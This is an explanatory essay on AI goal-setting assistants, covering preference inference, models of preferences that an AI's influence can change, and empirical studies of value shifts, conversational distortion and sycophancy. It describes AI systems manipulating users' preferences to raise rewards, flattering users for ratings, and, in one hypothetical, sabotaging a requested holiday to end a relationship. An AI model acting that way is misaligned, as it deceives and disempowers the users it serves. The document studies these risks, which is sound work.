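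In practice, a change may make content both more moreish and more valuable. It then benefits Ruth only if the added value of the tips she wanted exceeds what she loses from the ones she didn't. If v = 3 + 0.8p, the value of a session rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 9.2 at p = 0.8, while use rises throughout. In this case, engagement is a reasonable proxy for value up to six tips per session and a misleading one after that.

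Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a platform's owners want only to make its users happy. The problem comes from how the owners interpret users' behaviour, so a charity running Ruth's coach could make the same mistake as a company that sells advertising. The researchers suggest that platforms use other data, even in small amounts, to learn what kind of content they are offering. In the Bloom trial, for instance, activity data showed that heavier use of the app had not led to more exercise.

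The model is theoretical, and its assumption that only the considered self's preferences are real is contestable. Ruth's considered plan is to skip dinner and lose 10 kg. If she smells the lasagne and sits down with her children anyway, that would count as a lapse under the model, even though her impulse served her values better than her plan did.

### Unusual preferences and systematic mistakes

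*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general method for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. It starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. If Ruth regularly takes a path by the river that adds five minutes to her walk, such an algorithm might infer that the river is worth more to her than the five minutes. To do so, it needs an assumption about how well she chooses, typically that she picks the best option or at least tends to pick better ones.

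People who act against their own plans violate that assumption. Suppose Ruth says nothing about her goals and spends every evening on the sofa. Perhaps the sofa is worth 5 to her and a run is worth 2, and she chooses well. Or perhaps the run is worth 5 and the sofa 2, but she always gives in to whatever is easiest. She would stay on the sofa in either case, so another thousand evenings of data would not help an algorithm decide between them. A good assistant would leave her alone in the first case and help her go for a run in the second.

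*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they value. Ruth's case suggests why, since the simplest explanation of her evenings may well be that she always does what she values most, which would mean she could never make a mistake.

The algorithm therefore needs a further assumption about when people choose badly. A designer might assume that decisions Ruth makes in advance reflect her values better than those she makes when tired. If she packs her running shoes every morning and never takes them out of the bag, the algorithm could infer that she wants to run. But the designer supplied that assumption, and the lasagne example shows how it can go wrong. Any assistant that tries to infer a person's own goals has this problem. HeartSteps and Oralytics avoid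 it because their designers had already decided that more walking and better brushing are good.

### Combining what people say with what they do

The assistant shouldn't rely only on what Ruth says she wants, because stated goals are unreliable too, as her diet showed, and so are people's estimates of time and value. Behaviour can correct some of these errors. If Ruth says she'll run before breakfast but hasn't been up before eight in a month, her record is a better guide to when she'll run than her plan.

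What people say can help an assistant interpret ambiguous behaviour, even if they aren't always candid. Suppose an assistant considers the two accounts of Ruth's evenings equally likely and asks whether she would have liked to go for a run. It assumes that she would say yes 90% of the time if she wanted to run and gave in, and 30% of the time if she preferred the sofa, because people like to sound active. If she says yes, the odds that she wanted to run become 90 to 30, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%. The assistant learns more about what she wanted from this one unreliable answer than it could from observing a thousand evenings, although the result depends on the assumed 90% and 30%.

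The closest thing to a large test of combining the two sources is a trial of walking prompts in the Fitbit app. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users in the United States for 60 days and analysed 7,711 of them. One group received no prompts from the study. The others received one a day about a possible barrier to exercise, such as poor planning or a lack of social support, and differed only in how the app chose its topic and time:

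- At random.
- From a survey at the start, with more prompts about the barriers people had reported and more at the time of day they preferred.
- With a learning algorithm that used the survey answers together with recent steps, earlier prompts and users' ratings of them.

The algorithm's reward was the percentage change in steps over the 24 hours after a prompt, compared with the person's usual level. If Ruth usually walks 5,000 steps and walks 6,000 after a prompt, the reward is 0.2. Unlike the half-hour reward in HeartSteps, this one doesn't increase when a prompt only moves a walk from six o'clock to five.

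Prompts based on the survey alone had no significant advantage over random ones. After one month, people with the learning algorithm took 238 more daily steps than those with survey-based prompts, 218 more than those with random prompts and 296 more than those with no prompts. At two months, which the researchers had chosen as the main comparison, they still took 210 more daily steps than the group without prompts, but their lead over the other two groups was no longer statistically significant.

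People's initial survey answers were thus a poor basis for two months of prompts, and adding data on their behaviour seems to have helped for a while. Lee and colleagues suggest that a single survey can't capture barriers that change from day to day. The trial doesn't show that combining the two works better than using behaviour alone, because no group had an algorithm that ignored the survey. The paper also contradicts itself on how often the algorithm chose prompts at random. Its formula, read literally, gives 70% to 80% of the time, but the next sentence implies the reverse. If the formula is right, these random choices could have hidden much of the benefit of the algorithm's learning.

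The researchers had already decided that everyone should walk more, and they surveyed people about what stopped them. A trial about goals would need three groups, with assistants that relied on what people said, what they did, or both. Step counts couldn't show which assistant worked best, since people in the three groups might end up with different goals. The researchers would have to ask participants some months later whether they were glad they had pursued their goals.

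## What happens when the assistant changes the user's goals

Asking people months later whether they are glad they pursued a goal reliably shows whether an assistant helped them only if their standards have stayed the same. An assistant that talks to a user every day might change what the user wants, and the user would then judge its help by preferences it had helped create. Its designers therefore have to decide which preferences count when a user's earlier and later ones conflict.

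### Alice's two instructions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

The earlier Alice gave her instruction for exactly this situation. She expected to be tempted and had a good reason not to give in, and an instruction that lapses as soon as she asks is no use to her. But the later Alice is the one who will eat the meal, and she may know something her earlier self didn't, such as that her doctor has lifted the restrictions. She may also have decided that she was too strict, and adults are normally free to change their minds about dinner. (Whether a product should offer binding instructions at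 all is a question about user control.)

It also isn't clear that her preferences have changed, since she may just be hungry. Carroll and colleagues think passing states like hunger generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person wants, but they point out that current methods of learning preferences can't reliably distinguish such states from real changes in preference.

In another version of the story, the assistant causes the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. She would have been horrified by this outcome before the change, but the assistant would now score well on a satisfaction survey.

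### A model in which preferences can change

The decision process behind HeartSteps has states, actions and one fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on the history.) They add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the move from state s to state s′ by action a. The rule for what happens next is

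T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a. In this model, the assistant's actions can therefore change what Ruth wants as well as her circumstances.

To choose a policy, the assistant has to add up rewards, so someone has to decide which θ should score each step. This choice doesn't matter when one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Otherwise, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. Even complete knowledge of the person's present and future preferences wouldn't determine what the assistant should do without a further value judgement.

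Bob's case is normatively ambiguous. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob as a conspiracy theorist and Bob in his natural state score these actions very differently.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
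| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he would have become a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob always wants to see it.

Suppose the designers score each step by how Bob feels at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob is judging it. Every later one scores 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob throughout scores a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10H.

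| Steps (H) | Leave Bob alone | Influence Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though nobody asked it to. The objective contains an *influence incentive*, which rewards a system for changing what the user wants. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates this incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

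They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. Suppose the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it. A system that scores each step by how the person feels at the time will then cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. A large initial loss of reward only means that the system must plan further ahead.

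A shorter horizon would protect Bob, since a system that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves him alone. It also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes longer than the horizon, but it can encourage other kinds. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gives readers a brief thrill and then makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account. The walking app's discount factor poses a similar dilemma, since a low γ encouraged nagging but a high one gives more weight to the delayed rewards of influencing the user.

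### Why the user's first preferences are not a safe standard

An obvious fix is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. The system would then gain nothing from making Bob easier to please. If he began in his natural state, it would never show him a conspiracy theory.

If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, however, it would show him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he returned to his natural state and wanted them to stop, the system would influence him again, because it would still be acting on the preferences it first learned. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories if he was still under the system's influence.

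A therapy chatbot could do this to someone more sympathetic, such as Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he would eventually have questioned without it. Ruth could have the same problem with an assistant that learned her preferences in the week she typed "lose 10 kg by June".

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences can even reward it for changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further time step as one at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even after he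 wants to stop.

Carroll and colleagues classify this as undesirable influence, but Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness, and some people would think the poems worth the unhappiness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts on such cases are value judgements and that readers may disagree.

### Eight notions of alignment

Altogether, the paper compares eight objectives that a designer might adopt when preferences can change.

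| Notion | How it scores the assistant's actions | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection, and influences Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with | Locks in a bad start, and can make Derek miserable |
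| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | Gives no credit for improving on those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By present preferences, but only allowing policies that leave the course of those preferences unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan |
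| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, all of which must do at least as well as without the assistant | Often permits only doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble the ways existing systems are trained. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate a response after reading it. A model can then raise its score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This may help explain the sycophancy that Anthropic found in guidance conversations. These comparisons are approximate, and Carroll and colleagues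 make them only under simplifying assumptions.

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal, along with constrained real-time reward. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The system chooses a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. The assistant can therefore change Ruth's preferences, but only if she would be at least as well off as without the assistant, judged both by her present preferences and by any she could end up with. For example, it might help her to like going to bed earlier if she would value the sleep under all of these preferences.

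Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails the test because natural Bob objects. Nudging people to exercise also fails if they dislike being nudged, even if they would later be grateful. Doing nothing is not always neutral either. If Alice's dinner doesn't arrive unless the assistant orders it, ordering it leaves the earlier Alice worse off than inaction would, so the assistant must refuse. The earlier Alice gets her way only because doing nothing happens to give her what she wants.

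Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers can limit an assistant to unambiguously good help, which often means very little help, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what they owe each other's future selves. Their examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

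### Objections to the model

One objection is that the system should find the single true reward function behind Bob's changing opinions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, and even if it does, they see no practical way to find it. Researchers would need either a correct model of every human bias or feedback from a fully informed and unbiased Bob, who doesn't exist. As with Ruth's evenings on the sofa, they can't tell from his behaviour alone which of his choices are mistakes.

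A more technical objection is that the model is unnecessary because a designer could include Bob's cognitive state in the ordinary state and use one reward function that depends on it. But the designer would still have to decide how that function scores showing Bob a conspiracy theory when he objects now and will approve later. Scoring it by his feelings at each step would be the same as using real-time reward.

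The boldest objection is that the result may be acceptable. If the numbers are right, Bob gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses in becoming one, so perhaps the system should influence him. This assumes that a person's welfare is a sum over time and that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The two Bobs could also exaggerate. If natural Bob reported a loss of 1,000 to protect himself, influence would produce a net gain only from the 13th step. If the conspiracy theorist then reported a gain of 1,000 per step, influence would produce a net gain from the third step again.

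Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can evaluate the changes to their goals. Bob could then object both to seeing the material and to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would help when people know which changes they want, but many changes are hard to judge in advance.

### A ten-minute conversation that shifted people's values

These examples involve systems that gain something by changing the user. A chatbot may also shift what people care about even when its instructions don't tell it to push them in any direction. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person was considering a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked the city where they lived. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but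 his stepfather insisted on law school. The third had signed a lease two hours away from the younger sibling he cared for.

After writing their advice on each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well each of 19 short descriptions of people with different values matched themselves. Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma, but 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before advising on the middle one. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason, without recommending anything or advocating any value.

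The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. It appeared in the same chat window, but they could not reply. The researchers had produced the text from the output of the same three models, so both groups read AI-written text but only one had a conversation.

The main measure was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, over social ones, such as security and care for others. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values.

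| Chatbot | Shift relative to control, in scale points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of this came from *self-enhancement*, the group of values that covers achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others, but the measure compares each value with the person's average rating, so a rise in some values makes the rest look lower.

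The shift was brief. The dilemmas took about six minutes in all, and by the questionnaire after the last one, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, none of them statistically significant. The experiment took place in one session, so it can't show whether daily conversations would have a cumulative effect.

The study also doesn't show that the conversation caused the shift. People in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the middle task, and the extra time to think might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on an emphasis on personal achievement common in Western countries, but they did not test this. They also did not score which course of action people recommended, so the study doesn't show whether the shift changed the advice. Participants considered strangers' dilemmas and might respond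 differently to their own.

Still, even a brief shift could matter if someone sets a goal while it lasts. Suppose Ruth talks through her options with a coach and then commits to a year of evening classes for a promotion. Her priorities may be back to normal that night, but the goal will still be in her plan. Rahman and colleagues warn that an assistant that asks about values just after a conversation may record a temporary profile, and they suggest measuring values beforehand or checking them again later. Their advice applies to GROW's values survey.

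Participants' opinions of the chatbot would not have revealed the shift. They rated all three models favourably, and those ratings did not significantly predict whose values had moved. (How often chatbots distort people's values in ordinary use is a separate question, which needs data from real conversations.)

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. But Teng and others measured judgements on particular moral questions, while Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities, so the bot's instructions may not fully explain the difference in duration.

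### Growth and manipulation

Influence isn't always bad. People hire trainers and see therapists partly to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and whose AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to give them even when she is tired.

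Diana's scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a general rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. The model leaves out whatever separates growth from manipulation in these cases. People usually look for that difference in what the person would have agreed to beforehand, what they approve of afterwards, or how the change came about.

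| Case | Wanted beforehand? | Approved afterwards? | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | Repeated exposure to conspiracy theories |
| Diana starts to enjoy workouts | No | Yes | An open nudge |
| Alice stops worrying about her diet | No | Yes | Soothing words about a real health problem |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No | Encouragement |

Requiring agreement beforehand respects the person who exists now, and it would stop the systems that influenced Bob and Alice. But it would also rule out most changes people can't appreciate until they have made them. If Ruth has always hated running, she may be unable to imagine looking forward to it. Requiring agreement can also allow bad changes, as when Derek agreed to a life he came to dislike. Prior agreement works better when it covers a process. Diana might reject tonight's nudge but have signed up for a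 trainer last month because she knew she would resist exercising. Like Alice's first instruction, that sign-up is evidence of what she wants, though it may not settle whether she can cancel it tonight.

Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because successful manipulation also produces it. Bob, Diana and Alice all approve. Approval counts for more if the person has spent time away from the assistant, knows what it did and has seen how things turned out. Alice might stop approving after her next blood test. Regret is more informative, since a system trying to please Derek is unlikely to have aimed for it.

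Bob and Diana differ most clearly in how the change came about. The trainer openly proposes a workout, and Diana can judge the result from how she feels. Bob approves of the conspiracy theories because he has come to believe them, so his approval is only as reliable as the theories. Lying, exploiting fear and hiding relevant facts all make it harder for a person to judge the change for themselves. A useful test is whether Ruth would still accept a new goal if she knew everything the assistant had done to bring it about.

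But telling her may not be enough to protect her. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier research in which people wrote about a controversial topic with a language model that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards the model's, most of them didn't notice, and warnings made no difference. Nor is it fully reassuring if the assistant uses only honest means. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, the models had instructions not to persuade anyone, and people's priorities still moved, perhaps because of which considerations the models emphasised.

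I would therefore judge an assistant mainly by how it influences the person, and use the person's agreement as a check. If the assistant was open and truthful, the person agreed to the process, and they still approve after some time away, we have good reason to call the change growth. When these tests conflict, as they do for Derek, someone still has to make the value judgement that Carroll and colleagues could not eliminate.

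### Goals that drift away from their purpose

A person's goals can also go wrong while their values stay the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People arrange their goals in a hierarchy, with lower-level goals meant to serve higher-level ones. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk.

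*Goal drift* happens when aligned goals gradually become misaligned. Chin and colleagues give the example of a newlywed couple whose aims in life diverge over the years, but it can also happen within one person. Suppose Ruth takes up running to spend time with her daughter. Her coach suggests a faster 5 km, then a 10 km, then a half-marathon. By autumn she is training alone every Sunday while her daughter stays at home. Ruth accepted every step and still cares about her daughter as much as ever, but her running no longer serves its original purpose.

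A goal can also become misaligned when the person keeps it unchanged. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a tourist stuck in heavy traffic on the way to the airport insists on catching the planned flight, when booking a later one would better serve the higher-level goal of enjoying the holiday. An assistant that measures success by whether users complete their goals will tend to make it harder for them to reset a lower-level goal like this one, because it counts an abandoned goal as a failure even when abandoning it was sensible.

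Ruth's drift calls for a different remedy from Bob's change. Asking Bob whether he is happy with the result achieves little, because he now judges it by different standards. Ruth, however, can still recognise the problem by her own standards if someone asks what the running was for. The assistant can ask this only if it has stored the purpose along with the goal, and the goal-setting bots in the previous studies mostly did not.

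Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control over their lives through AI far less capable than the superintelligence that most discussions of the subject focus on. They also argue that how much control a person has depends on which level of goal is considered. If Ruth gives up the half-marathon and runs with her daughter again, she has failed at a lower-level goal and regained a higher one. Their account is theoretical, and they offer no data on how often assistants cause drift.

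### When a person wants conflicting things at once

The hierarchy works best for someone who knows their highest-level goals. Chin and colleagues say that aligning one person's goals is easier than aligning those of a company and its drivers, because a single person is free to choose their own lower-level goals. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay, argues that people aren't unified enough for this. It models a person as a set of parts that share a picture of the world but have different motives, and a process that combines what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better process would produce.

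Each reading can mislead an assistant. Suppose someone asks for help to be more productive at work. An assistant that serves only the stated request might notice that friends, family, sport and art also take up the person's attention, and try to make them care less about all four. This would serve their wish to be productive at the expense of the other things they value.

An assistant that tries to serve the hidden parts could do something worse. In the essay's example, a user asks for a nice holiday destination to visit with their partner. The assistant concludes that the user stays in the relationship only because they fear living alone, and would want to leave after enough reflection. It books a horrible place to provoke a break-up. Even if the assistant is right about the relationship, the user asked for a holiday and hasn't decided to separate.

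Conflicting motives also complicate Alice's case. She may have wanted both her health and the burger all along, and expressed a different desire each time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would give priority to her considered self, but Ruth's dinner with her children showed that acting on an impulse can serve someone's values better than following a plan.

Carroll and colleagues hope that people's preferences about their own preferences, such as which of their motives they would like to win, could help distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. The essay objects that these preferences conflict too, and that people may have many stable ways to reconcile them. For example, Ruth might wish she cared less about her weight and, on another day, wish she had more discipline.

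The essay doesn't see letting the parts bargain as a full solution either. It cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy can't be improved for one party without harming another, it must, over time, give priority to whichever party best predicts what the machine will observe. If Ruth's parts worked like this, the ambitious part that forecasts deadlines accurately might gradually outweigh the part that loves her children but is bad with dates. The essay calls this "somewhat cruel", because being good at prediction doesn't make a motive more important.

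One reader of the essay proposed giving up on learning values and having AI do what people say without causing damage. Another replied that people disagree about what counts as damage, for instance over cosmetic surgery. The essay's author added that almost any action carries some risk, so a strict ban on damage can mean doing nothing, the same problem that limits ParetoUD.

A different reader argued that thinking and arguing about values is part of being human, and that AI should leave such decisions to people as an end in itself. Alice's assistant might then remind her that she asked it to refuse, repeat the reason she gave and ask what has changed. This lets her weigh her earlier instruction against her present request herself, though it doesn't establish which has the better claim. If she wants to cancel the instruction for good, she may do better to decide the next day, when she is no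 longer hungry and any effect of the conversation has had time to fade.

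## How mistaken goals are detected in use

Alice left her assistant an earlier instruction to compare with the new one, so it can ask her what has changed. Most users leave nothing so clear. Ruth can't tell her coach that losing 10 kg is a mistake before she notices it herself, so the coach or its developer has to rely on indirect signs. Six of these are fairly easy to collect, but a person who reaches a misspecified goal counts as a success on most of them.

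| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Confusing, rude or useless help | A bad goal that the user enjoys discussing |
| Continued use | Help that people don't find worth their time | Help that holds their attention and does them no good |
| Adherence (doing what the plan says) | A plan that doesn't fit the person's life | A bad plan that the person follows faithfully |
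| Goal attainment | Unrealistic goals and poor planning | A goal that wasn't worth reaching |
| Self-concordance | A goal that someone pursues from guilt or pressure | A goal that rests on a false belief |
| Later regret | A goal that disappointed the person who pursued it | Any mistake the person never notices |

### What the six signals can show

General satisfaction is a weak signal, since it didn't distinguish the algorithm's goal suggestions from random ones in the 2022 experiment. Questions about usefulness did, but they might still miss the problem with Ruth's diet, because in April, after losing 6 kg, she would probably call the goal useful.

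Whether people keep using an assistant can be a misleading sign of whether it has the right goal. The Bloom coach greatly increased use of the app but not exercise. People also stop for reasons other than a mistaken goal. Some students left GROW because they had exams, and Ruth might delete a running app because running has become a habit.

If Ruth skips every 6 a.m. run, something is wrong, but her adherence record doesn't show whether the trouble is the hour, her knee or the goal. If she plans to skip dinner every night and does, her record is perfect even if the plan is bad for her. In the water-drinking experiment, points raised adherence to a habit the researchers had chosen, but points might also have raised adherence to a habit that did people no good.

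Attainment also fails to show whether a goal was mistaken. In Schimpf's trial of career goals, people with the AI coach reported more progress than people without support, but had no better reasons for pursuing their goals. A developer who judges an assistant by attainment will also favour easy goals, such as clearing the garage, over harder ones, such as founding a running club.

Self-concordance is a more relevant measure because it concerns the person's reasons for pursuing a goal. In the 2022 experiment, it was lower for the algorithm's suggestions than for goals people chose themselves, so it may detect goals that people don't feel are theirs. But a coach that agrees with Ruth that her weight makes her tired could raise her self-concordance score by making her more convinced of it.

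Regret has an advantage over the other five, because by the time people express it they have seen how pursuing the goal affected them. In August, Ruth knows that she reached her target and is still tired. But people can also regret a good goal because of bad luck, as Ruth might if she tore a ligament while training for a sensible 5 km. The morning after her first run is too soon to ask her, and five years later she may have forgotten why she started. Bob, who came to believe the conspiracy theories, may never regret believing them. Someone who does regret a goal may stop using the assistant, so the developer never hears about it.

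### Signs of distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regret, and for conditions that might lead to it, in 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. The conversations covered every subject, from software to marriage, and presumably few were about setting goals.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. By "values" they mean principles that guide someone across many situations, which is close to the sense in which Ruth values having energy. An assistant can contribute to each of these failures. The examples and rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which imagines someone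 deciding whether to leave a job.

| Potential for | What the conversation could lead to | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user forms false beliefs | Claude gives them a wrong idea of which other jobs would suit them | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments, or the understanding of their own values, to the assistant | They start to weigh job titles and pay above the creative work they care about | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
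| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | They send a cover letter that Claude wrote and that omits their real motives | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion counts as severe only when a user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Someone who let Claude choose a single career goal would probably score lower, so the rate of moderate distortion may matter more for goal-setting than the rate of severe distortion.

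To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models do the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive because the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". In a separate test, the filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

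Severe cases are so rare that small classification errors matter. If the classifier wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,600 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would account for half of the 1 in 1,300 rate. A check of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, can't detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%), compared with about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, so an average over all conversations understates the risk for an assistant that mostly discusses people's lives.

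One group of conversations, which the researchers rated moderate, comes close to goal-setting. Users asked about spending, dating, careers and self-improvement. Claude told them what they should do and prescribed strict routines without asking what they valued, and many users adopted these prescriptions as their own standards. They might later rate those goals highly on a self-concordance questionnaire. The users had mostly asked for this kind of verdict. Across the study, people sought Claude's judgment far more often than they disputed it.

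Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*, which may make distortion more likely but are not harmful in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. The potential for distortion mostly rose with the severity of each factor, though this link could have been strengthened because the same model rated the factors and the potential for distortion from the same text. A developer could still use these factors to decide which users to check on first.

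A conversation can be rated severe even if no one came to harm. The researchers usually couldn't tell what users truly valued or what they did next, so they searched separately for statements suggesting that distortion had occurred. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users in the second group had sent a relative or romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". Each of those messages would count as a success under an adherence measure.

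People may follow advice without regret and still not benefit from it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, one led by Luettgau and the other by Kirk. Neither trial found a discernible long-term gain in well-being, although people readily follow the advice, according to the title of Luettgau's paper.

Regret was a poor way to detect false beliefs, because most people who adopted them kept believing them. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments in the December sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depends on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation. It would miss a person who set a goal in December and regretted it in March.

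Users' ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the text suggested that users had acted against their values, but still above average when users had adopted a false belief. The lower ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers identified such actions partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly.

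In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, and the researchers couldn't determine why. The people who press a rating button may also have changed, and they may never have been typical of Claude's users. Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots, and those chatbots also respond differently to the same request.

### Experiments with flattering advisers

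The ratings aren't enough to establish that agreement made people like a conversation, because the people and topics also varied. Researchers need to assign the adviser at random to test that. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that did so with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of them had already appeared in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

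The researchers first measured how often 11 language models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The rate may be lower now, because the tests ran between March and August 2025 and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

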